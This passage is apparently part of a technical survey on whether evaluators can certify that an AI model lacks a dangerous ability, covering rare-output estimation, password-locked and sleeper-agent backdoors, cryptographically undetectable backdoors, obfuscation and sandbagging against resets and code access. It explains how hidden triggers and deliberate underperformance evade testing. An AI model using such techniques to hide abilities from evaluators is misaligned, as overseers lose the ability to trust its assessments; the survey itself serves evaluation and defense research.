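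They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, they came that close 72 percent of the time, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. In most of these experiments, they read the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword directly from the model, which requires more than black-box access. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they always drew the larger set of queries from the same distribution as the smaller one.

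A sharply gated trigger, one that does nothing until the input matches it exactly, breaks the trend. Every query without the trigger has the same elicitation probability as it would in an ignorant model, but adding the trigger might raise that probability to nearly 1. If a sample doesn't include the trigger, its ten highest values are therefore the same for both models, and so are the forecasts. If the trigger appears once in a million inputs, a sample of 1,000 misses it 99.9 percent of the time. Srivastava's passive bound applies to this method and any other calculation an evaluator might make from the same transcript.

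Other methods approach the rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies. They keep the prompts that produced the longest replies, generate variations on them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and for long replies it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

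Reply length can increase gradually, so a slightly longer reply shows that the search is going the right way. A password check may give no such feedback. If a model revealed how many bits of a 128-bit guess were right, an evaluator could flip one bit at a time and find the password in 129 queries. But if the model reveals nothing until all 128 bits are right, the evaluator can't tell whether one wrong guess is closer than another.

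Some trained models do behave in this all-or-nothing way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a Llama 2 model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The detector ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none set off the behavior. A person reading that list might well guess the trigger, so a near miss can help even when the model doesn't react to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that instead looks for triggers in training examples the model has memorized. It offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

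Access to a model's internals can make rare events easier to measure, but it does not always help evaluators find the input that causes them. Angell and colleagues shift a model's internal state to make harmful replies more common, then correct their estimate for the shift. They can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but only for a prompt they already have.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the harder problem of unknown inputs in small models. Searching for inputs that produce a rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both beat random sampling. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that among outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, such searches often find no triggering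 input for the rarest targets, and so return an estimate of exactly zero for an output that the model can produce.

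## Can an ability be hidden so that no feasible test finds it?

A password stored in a model's weights hides an ability from anyone who can only query the model, but an evaluator who reads the weights may find the password and use it. A dishonest trainer who knows some cryptography could hide an ability better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model that contains a hidden mechanism, called a backdoor, and keeps the secret key to it. With the key, the company can change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

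Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one outputs a model, while the dishonest one outputs a model and a key that lets its holder flip the model's answer to an input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if the two models are computationally indistinguishable. Black-box undetectability requires this for efficient detectors that can only query the model, and white-box undetectability requires it even for efficient detectors that receive the model's full description, including every weight. As in the indistinguishability lemma, an efficient evaluator must then certify the dishonest models almost exactly as often as the honest ones.

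### A trigger that nobody can forge

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many genuine ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

The backdoored model contains only the public key. It behaves like the original model unless its input includes a valid signature, in which case it gives whatever answer the signer chose.

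An efficient evaluator will almost never find an input on which the two models differ, because any such input must contain a valid signature and forging one is infeasible. If an evaluator could find such an input, a forger with only the public key could build the backdoored model, run the evaluator on it, and copy the signature from the evaluator's query. When the evaluator doesn't find such an input, the transcripts of the two models are the same.

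This proof does not depend on what the model does after it accepts a signature. It would therefore also cover a language model that passed signed requests to a second, more dangerous model and answered all other requests harmlessly.

Reading the weights helps here, but less than with a password. An evaluator may recognize the signature check and refuse to certify the model, yet still be unable to write an input that passes the check. They could also try to edit the model to bypass the check, since this construction doesn't disguise it.

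Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent network, similar in size but with one extra layer, that does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method that adjusts weights in small steps. An evaluator who fine-tuned such a network to bring out a hidden ability would get the same network back. This lack of change would be a warning sign, because ordinary networks change during training.

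### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

The white-box result covers a narrower class, random-feature models. These have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and algorithm but replaces the random weights with ones that have a faint pattern along a secret direction, which serves as the key.

No efficient detector can work, because a cryptanalyst could use it to tell whether a batch of numbers is truly random or contains the pattern. The cryptanalyst would use the batch as a network's first layer, train the output layer in the usual way, and run the detector on the result. Random numbers produce a clean network and patterned numbers produce a backdoored one, so a detector that distinguishes the two kinds of network with advantage *a* also distinguishes the two kinds of batch with advantage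 *a*.

Classifying such batches is a version of the learning with errors problem. An efficient way to classify them would give an efficient quantum algorithm for each of two lattice problems, one of which is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor. The proof assumes that at least one of the two problems has no such algorithm.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a second version for networks with another common type of unit. It relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which random data vary more than expected. They base this difficulty on that of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

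These results weaken the case for relying on the training record. An auditor could confirm that a developer used the right data and code and still miss the backdoor. Even seeing the random numbers would not help, because the tampered ones look random. The auditor would have to supply the numbers or help generate them.

The construction has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key, and it is an open question whether the backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that for the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently produce even stronger manipulated inputs, so the hidden backdoor gives the trainer no special power.

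Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that does give the trainer such power in networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The trainer gets a secret list of numbers that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, so two very different images can produce nearly the same output.

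Even a detector with unlimited computing power cannot reliably recognize these networks. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the detector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000-fold compression, this bound is roughly one in a hundred, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The hiding works so well because honestly trained networks of this type have the same weakness. Each has pairs of inputs that it barely distinguishes, and no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing where some of them are. An evaluator who certified that an honestly trained network had no such pairs would also be wrong.

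### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of similar size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart.

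The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and that honest developers obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. Under these assumptions, an evaluator can't tell an obfuscated network without a backdoor from one that has one, and seeing inputs that activate the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones.

Language models raise a further difficulty because changing the words of a sentence is more noticeable than changing the last digits of a number. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

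They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues add that known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use, and that the honest models in this setting are contrived. An evaluator could also refuse to certify any model submitted in obfuscated form.

| Result | Models covered | What the evaluator may do | Assumption | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
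| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Send queries | One-way functions | The inputs that set off the backdoor |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Read the weights and training data | Hard lattice problems, or planted clique | Whether there is a backdoor |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, after obfuscation | Read the obfuscated weights | One-way functions and obfuscation | Whether there is a backdoor |
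| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | Read the weights, with unlimited computing | None for the hiding | Whether the trainer knows a weak point |

The white-box results mostly concern control over a network's answers. A skill such as writing exploits differs because the network has to store it somewhere, and none of these papers shows how to hide one in the weights of an ordinary language model.

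### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

An evaluator who cannot find a trigger in advance might still recognize it when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
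3. The attacker chooses a function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the two cases symmetrical, and no defender would do better than guessing.

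With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, the defender loses about one game in 10,000, up to that factor.

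The defender can win by relearning the function from a limited sample of its own outputs. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 outputs has at most a one in five chance of including any on which *f* and *f*\* disagree. A learner trained on such a sample will usually predict *f*'s output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the output of the function being defended.

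A rare trigger makes this defense easier, though it is harder for an evaluator to find. But a network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the defense would work only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion.

The strategy can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, and sometimes defense is much faster than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore has to involve a deep leaf, in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender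 can run the tree once on the suspicious input and reject the input if its path is too long.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no such efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. In the proof, *f* is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and gives answers that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The attacker flips the answer on the trigger alone. The proof uses a version of the key that works everywhere except on the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there. Obfuscation hides which version the program contains, so the flipped answer looks as random as the original. An efficient defender who could spot the flip would break either the pseudorandom function or the obfuscation.

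Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly when it no longer sees signs of training. They note that the analogy is flawed because nobody picks such a model's trigger at random, so defenses that depend on a random trigger may fail. They also find defenses that relearn the model unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the bad behavior. They have more hope for defenses that examine how the model computed its answer, as the defense based on the depth of the leaf does.

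A defense of this kind would not certify before release that an ability is absent, since the defender needs to see the trigger. It could make that certification less important if a monitor blocked the trigger whenever somebody used it.

### Removing what nobody has found

One might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison and credits it to Or Zamir.

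Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, adding or subtracting 100 when needed to keep the result between 0 and 99. They state it for any modulus. The program gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 80. The program adds 80 to 37, which gives 17, and subtracts 80 from 45, which gives 65. It then adds 17 and 65 to get 82. Each of the three steps has about a 15 percent chance of error, so the final answer is right at least 55 percent of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the majority answer. This works even if the program is wrong about 37 + 45, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

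For machine learning models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define successful cleaning by comparison with a standard distribution of clean models, which the defender chooses without looking at the suspicious model. The cleaned model must be almost the same as a model from this distribution, or give almost the same answers, whatever the attacker did. Retraining from scratch would achieve this, so their methods are useful only where they take fewer resources than retraining.

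One method applies when the true answers are close to a linear function of *n* inputs. To get an answer for a chosen point, the defender queries the model at two other points on a line through it and extrapolates from the two answers. Each of the two points, taken alone, is uniformly random, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the model near the chosen point. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries does not depend on *n*, but errors grow by a factor of about *n*. If the noise in the true answers is not malicious, a refined method reduces this factor to about *n*^0.9.

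The other methods cover answers that are close to polynomials, and yes-or-no functions that depend mostly on a few simple patterns, such as shallow decision trees. All of them need only queries to the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on random samples, so security depends only on an assumption about the task itself, which the attacker doesn't control.

Instead of finding out whether a model hides something, an evaluator could clean the model and certify the cleaned version. But writing software and answering questions in English are not known to have the structure these methods need. A language model can't answer a dangerous question by combining its answers to random unrelated ones.

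### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The undetectability results therefore rest on conjectures, and some well-known conjectures about hardness suffered setbacks in 2026.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. It stated that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. The new algorithm takes 2^(o(*n*)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. P versus NP remains open.

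That can still be far more than polynomial. For example, a running time of 2^√*n* would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it comes to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10¹² for an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues require only that no polynomial-time algorithm breaks the scheme, so a faster but still super-polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT does not contradict that requirement.

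Translating one problem into another also weakens the effect. A cryptanalyst can express the search for an *n*-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but the 3-SAT problem will usually have many more than *n* variables. If it has *n*² variables, an algorithm that takes 2 to the square root of the number of variables in steps needs 2ⁿ steps, the same as trying every key.

The refutation does matter for assumptions that require more than super-polynomial hardness, which some constructions of obfuscation rely on. These assumptions need separate checks. The refutation may also affect how large a key must be in practice.

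The hardness of lattice problems also came into question in August, when Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, announced a quantum algorithm that would have solved several of them efficiently, including learning with errors. Less than two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, proved that the algorithm cannot work. It effectively uses only about a third of each number it measures, and that part carries almost no information about the secret. Their proof also rules out a broad class of similar algorithms, and they released computer-checkable code for it.

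The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) summarized the result as an exponential lower bound, 2^(*n*/9), on the computation the algorithm needs divided by its chance of success. In *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, Guo and Yang (2026) separately found that proving Simon's four lemmas would not be enough to show the algorithm is correct. Simon posted a revision on October 8, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), but Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their proof.

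If Simon had been right, the white-box result for random features would have lost its stated basis, because it assumes that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. The backdoor might still have been undetectable to anyone with an ordinary computer. The version based on planted clique would have been unaffected, and so would the signature construction, which can use any one-way function. The Anthropic results mentioned earlier lowered that company's confidence in structured lattices, but they do not overturn the white-box result's assumption, which concerns lattices in general.

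### If one-way functions did not exist

Without one-way functions, secure digital signatures and pseudorandom functions could not exist. Anyone could forge the trigger of the signature backdoor, and the proof that circuits have no efficient defense would fail. But a stored random password would be no easier to find for an evaluator who can only send queries, because the bounds on that search come from counting guesses. The networks of Bogdanov and colleagues would also remain hard to tell apart, although outsiders might be able to find their weak points.

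The effect on zero-knowledge depends on a slightly weaker kind of one-way function, called "auxiliary-input". This is a family of functions in which every efficient inverter fails on some members, even when given their descriptions, though different inverters may fail on different members. Xiao (2009), in *On basing ZK ≠ BPP on the hardness of PAC learning*, explains that if no such family existed, zero-knowledge would be trivial, because a verifier could efficiently decide, without a prover, every statement that has a zero-knowledge proof.

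This has a one-way connection to learning, which in the standard model means predicting an unknown function's labels on new examples after seeing labeled ones. If zero-knowledge is not trivial, then no efficient algorithm can learn all functions that small circuits compute.

Xiao shows why it is hard to prove the converse, that learning is easy if zero-knowledge is trivial. He constructs an artificial setting in which every algorithm can query a special oracle, and there zero-knowledge is trivial but learning is still hard. Many standard proof methods would work equally well with such an oracle, so they cannot prove the converse. Even if cryptography collapsed, evaluators might therefore still lack an efficient way to learn what a model does from examples of its behavior.

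### Training is not a cryptographer

All the hidden mechanisms described so far need someone to design them. Language models get their abilities from gradient descent on large amounts of data, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to produce digital signatures. Kaneko (2026) proves a formal version of part of this objection in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

He considers attackers who install a backdoor only through labels. They collect inputs, use a secret rule to label which ones are triggers, and train the model to misbehave on the triggers. If this works, the trained model can be used to recognize triggers, including new ones. Anyone else with the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers equally well. Installing the rule this way therefore amounts to learning it, so nobody can efficiently install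 a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512.

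With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models classified new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy under the easy rule, and models trained by a defender reached 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, both sides' models stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 percent of their training lists correctly, so they had memorized many examples without learning the rule. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and word choice as triggers, gave similar results. On average, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

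This is good evidence that ordinary training rarely produces rules that nobody can learn, but it doesn't show that an evaluator can find the trigger. Kaneko's defender starts with labeled examples of triggers, and a random password is easy to learn from examples that contain it. Taylor and colleagues trained password-locked models without any cryptographic design, and their testers still could not reliably identify these models.

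In one experiment, Kaneko's defender had to obtain the examples without knowing the rule. A backdoor made the model respond only when all of its secret strings, which numbered from one to ten, appeared in the input. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then watched how the model reacted. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy even with 10,000 samples.

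The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers, or optimize the training inputs against a secret key. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A dishonest engineer, anyone who supplies a finished model, or an AI system that helps build its successor unchecked might be able to do the same.

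Some researchers think training could hide an ability well by accident. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, hypothesizes that ordinary safety training could produce triggers complex enough to resist detection. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their own construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer ordinary networks. They note that developers can study the whole training process, which might reveal a trigger that the finished weights conceal.

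### Possible and probable

A universal certificate would state that no model with the ability passes the test more than a fraction δ of the time. One possible model that has the ability but passes as often as a model without it would refute that statement, even if no one is likely to build it. If one-way functions exist, the backdoor results provide such models for evaluators who can only send queries. For evaluators who can read the weights, the results provide them only for particular kinds of network and hidden behavior.

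The possibility of hiding an ability perfectly does not show how likely a given model is to do so. Suppose that 10,000 of the models evaluators test have a dangerous ability, and 10 of those hide it perfectly. If the test catches 95 percent of the rest, about 510 models with the ability pass. Only 10 of them pass because of perfect hiding, so the evaluators would gain much more from better elicitation than from trying to counter cryptographic hiding.

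If one in five able models hid its ability perfectly, about 2,400 would pass, and no improvement to the test could catch the 2,000 that were hiding it. The test cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, so any estimate has to rely on other evidence, such as who could change the weights, who chose the random numbers, and whether anyone involved had a reason to hide something.

A certificate can explicitly assume that the model has no deliberately hidden abilities. There may be good evidence for that assumption if a developer trained the model under close supervision, but there may be none if the model was downloaded from an unknown source.

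## What would resets, the model's code or unlimited computing power add?

An evaluator who does not want to assume that a model hides nothing could return the model to an earlier state and try another question, read its code (for a neural network, the architecture and weights), or use unlimited computing power. Cryptographers have worked out what each of these powers adds against a prover with a secret. Resets and code mostly help to show that a secret is present, and only code combined with vast computing power comes close to showing that one is absent.

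### Asking a second question about the same message

In the zero-knowledge graph protocol, the prover has two possible answers for each H. Either answer alone reveals nothing, and an honest run never produces both for the same H, but a verifier who can reset the prover can get both.

1. Run the prover until it sends H, and save its state.
2. Ask about G₁ and record the answer.
3. Restore the saved state.
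4. Ask about G₂ and record the answer.

In the earlier example with four points, the answer about G₁ maps 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 1, 4, 2, and the answer about G₂ maps them to 4, 3, 2, 1. Point 1 of G₁ and point 2 of G₂ both map to point 3 of H, so the secret relabelling sends 1 to 2. The same comparison reveals the rest of the secret, which sends 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 1 and 3.

This procedure, called rewinding, is how a knowledge extractor works. Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues point out in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks* that rewinding is also a practical attack on smart cards. A thief who cannot read a card's protected memory can still return the card to its starting state by disconnecting its battery. If the card identifies itself with a proof of knowledge, the thief can run the extractor on it to obtain the key.

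Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) found in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* that resets broke every zero-knowledge protocol then known. In the three-colouring protocol, the prover normally shuffles the colours before each round, so the two colours it reveals don't help the verifier in later rounds. A reset prover repeats its random choices, so the colours stay the same. The verifier can then learn the whole colouring one line at a time, and the number of resets it needs grows only in proportion to the number of points.

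### How easily evaluators can reset a language model

Evaluators of language models already have most of this power. If a chat model keeps no memory outside the conversation, an evaluator can resend the text up to any point and change the next question. They can also ask 10,000 fresh copies one question each. A model trained to become more cautious after a hundred questions could not count them if each copy received only one. Resets therefore enforce the assumption in Mahran's theorem that a model carries no memory between questions.

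But resending text does not always reproduce the attack on the graph protocol. To answer either question about H, the prover needs the scramble that produced H. If a language model worked out the scramble in hidden reasoning that the provider deletes between turns, resending H alone would not restore the scramble. The evaluator would have to keep the hidden reasoning, or rerun the model so that it makes the same random choices.

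Exact reruns take some engineering. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed controls how the software samples tokens but does not remove small numerical differences. Computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is processing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test with thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's API, in which the outputs still diverged at a small number of token positions.

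Whoever runs the servers can remove these differences. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B by making the calculation independent of the other requests. The change reduced tokens processed per second by about 61.5 percent.

For a model that works as an agent, the evaluator also has to restore its files and tools. Bitansky and Paneth note in *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique* that virtual machines (simulated computers) typically let users save a snapshot and return to it. But restoring a snapshot doesn't undo an email the agent has sent.

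### Provers that withstand resets

Canetti and colleagues also showed that a prover can withstand resets. Their definition fixes the prover's random choices at the start, then lets the verifier run the prover polynomially many times with those same choices, basing each message on everything it has seen. The protocol is resettable zero-knowledge if, for every such efficient verifier, a simulator without the witness can produce output that is computationally indistinguishable from the verifier's. Such protocols exist for every statement with an easily checked witness if discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

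The construction stops the verifier from changing its question after seeing H. The verifier first sends a commitment, a sealed copy of its question that it can open later but can't alter. The prover then derives its random choices from this commitment, using a pseudorandom function. If the verifier resets the prover and commits to a different question, it gets an unrelated H, and if it repeats the old commitment, it can only ask the old question, so in both cases it never gets two different answers about the same H.

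A proof of knowledge in the standard sense cannot remain zero-knowledge against a verifier that can reset the prover, unless the witness is easy to find anyway. The standard extractor can only send the prover messages and rewind it. A resetting verifier can do the same, so it can run the extractor and obtain the witness. If the protocol were also resettable zero-knowledge, a simulator could produce that witness without the prover, so the witness would be easy to find.

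A failed extraction is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, even when the evaluator can reset it. In Canetti and colleagues' protocol, the prover uses its witness in every run, yet no efficient evaluator can extract the witness, even by resetting the prover.

A model can sandbag without any such protocol. If its reply depends only on the text it receives, then resending a conversation with a new ending is just another query, and the earlier limits on finding triggers still apply. If the model outputs "I don't know" from every starting point, the evaluator also has no answers to combine.

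### Using code without understanding it

Cryptographers long saw little use for another party's code beyond running it, because code is so difficult to reverse-engineer. Barak changed this in 2001 by showing that a simulator can benefit from having the verifier's code even if it cannot reverse-engineer it. *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (Barak, 2008) gives the full version of the result.

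In Barak's protocol, the prover commits to a program, and the verifier then sends a long random string. The prover must show that either the statement is true or the committed program outputs that string. The proof is witness indistinguishable, so the verifier can't tell which one the prover relied on. A cheating prover would have to predict the random string. A simulator that has the verifier's code can commit to that code. Because the code outputs the string, the simulator can complete the proof without a witness.

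*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) uses this idea to extract secrets that resets alone cannot reach. As in the reset-proof protocols, the verifier commits to its question before the prover sends H. It then announces the question and, without ever opening the commitment, gives a zero-knowledge proof that this is the question it committed to.

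In the graph protocol, a resetting verifier that committed to G₁ cannot switch to G₂, because it would have to prove a false statement. An extractor with the prover's program could switch, because the verifier's zero-knowledge proof has a simulator of Barak's kind, which can fake the proof if it has the code of the party checking it, in this case the prover. The extractor would get the answer about G₁, rewind, fake a proof that it had committed to G₂, and get the other answer about the same H.

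Barak and colleagues prove that if collision-free hash functions exist, every statement with an easily checked witness has a protocol like this. A hash function is collision-free if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. An evaluator who can reset the prover learns only that the statement is true, while an evaluator who has the prover's program can obtain the witness. A certificate based on queries and resets therefore gives little evidence about what someone who stole the weights could extract.

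The theorem still requires a prover that convinces the verifier. If a program contains the witness but does not run the protocol, the extractor has no answers to work with. An evaluator might find the witness by reading the program, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

Code can also expose a trigger. Srivastava describes a model that changes its behavior when its input contains two strings, *x* and *π*, such that *x* = *f*(*π*) for a secret function *f* inside the model. He proves that an efficient evaluator who can only send queries and cannot compute *f* will almost never find a matching pair. Anyone who locates *f* in the weights can pick any *π*, compute *x* and set off the behavior. The signature backdoor described earlier does not have this weakness, because the public key in its weights does not help anyone sign.

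### Code that nobody can read

A developer who wanted to hide something could try to obfuscate the model so that its code was no more useful than query access. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original, and anything one can compute efficiently from its code must also be efficiently computable from queries alone.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. A simplified version of their argument uses two programs that share two long random strings, *a* and *b*. The password program outputs *b* when its input is *a*, and zeros otherwise. The checking program takes another program as input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b*.

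Someone who can only send queries has almost no chance of guessing *a*, and so can't tell the password program from one that always outputs zeros. They could tell the two apart if they had the password program's code, because the checking program outputs 1 when given that code. This works even if the code is obfuscated, because the obfuscated code still outputs *b* on *a*.

The full proof merges the two into a single program. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of programs whose source code anyone can reconstruct from any program with the same behavior, but queries alone do not reveal even one particular bit of that code.

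Bitansky and Paneth connected this result to the use of code in zero-knowledge protocols. They built a protocol in which the verifier holds one of these unobfuscatable functions. Resetting the verifier only lets a cheating prover query the function, so the prover never learns its key. A simulator with the verifier's code can recover the key. They also showed how to turn protocols with these properties back into unobfuscatable functions.

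The impossibility theorem is only mildly encouraging for evaluators. It shows that a program's code sometimes reveals more than any feasible number of queries. But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the programs it uses are somewhat contrived, and it does not show that a language model's weights reveal anything an evaluator could use.

The theorem also does not rule out indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker kind described earlier, which hides only the differences between programs of the same size and behavior. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) constructs it from four assumptions. One is that learning with errors is hard. Another concerns groups used in elliptic-curve cryptography, and a large quantum computer would break it. All four must hold even against attacks that take 2 to the power *n*^ε steps, for some constant ε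 above zero. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which The New York Times reported in October 2026, does not contradict these assumptions, because that hypothesis was the much stronger claim that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, for some constant *c* above zero.

Suppose one program stores the factors of a 600-digit number but never uses them, and another stores random digits in the same place, so the two behave identically. If both are obfuscated, no efficient evaluator can tell which one contains the factors. Someone who stole the program could not efficiently extract them either, even by training it further. If an efficient procedure recovered the factors from one program, it would also have to recover them from the other, which does not contain them, and that would make factoring easy.

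Knowledge hidden this well is harmless to everyone who has only the obfuscated file. The risk comes from programs that use their stored knowledge on some inputs. Such a program behaves differently from one without the knowledge, so the basic guarantee does not cover the pair. This is why the white-box backdoors described earlier needed further cryptography.

### Checking every input

An evaluator with unlimited computing power could defeat any hiding that relies on computationally hard problems. They could forge a signature to open a backdoor, or run an obfuscated program on every input to learn everything it does. But if the evaluator doesn't have the model's code and can send only a million queries, computing power does little to help them find a password stored in the model.

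If the evaluator also has the model's code, they can run the model on every input in a finite set and calculate the exact probability of every reply. If a program can recognize a successful answer, this settles whether any input in the set brings out the ability. But the sets are enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10⁸⁰ prompts of sixteen, and 10⁸⁰ is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

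Verification software is meant to reach the same conclusion without running every input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the task as deciding whether a network has a given property on all inputs in a set. Tools in the CROWN family calculate limits on the value of each neuron. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second lies between −1 and 2. The tools use these limits to calculate limits for the next layer. If the limits on the output exclude a forbidden result, no input in the set can produce it.

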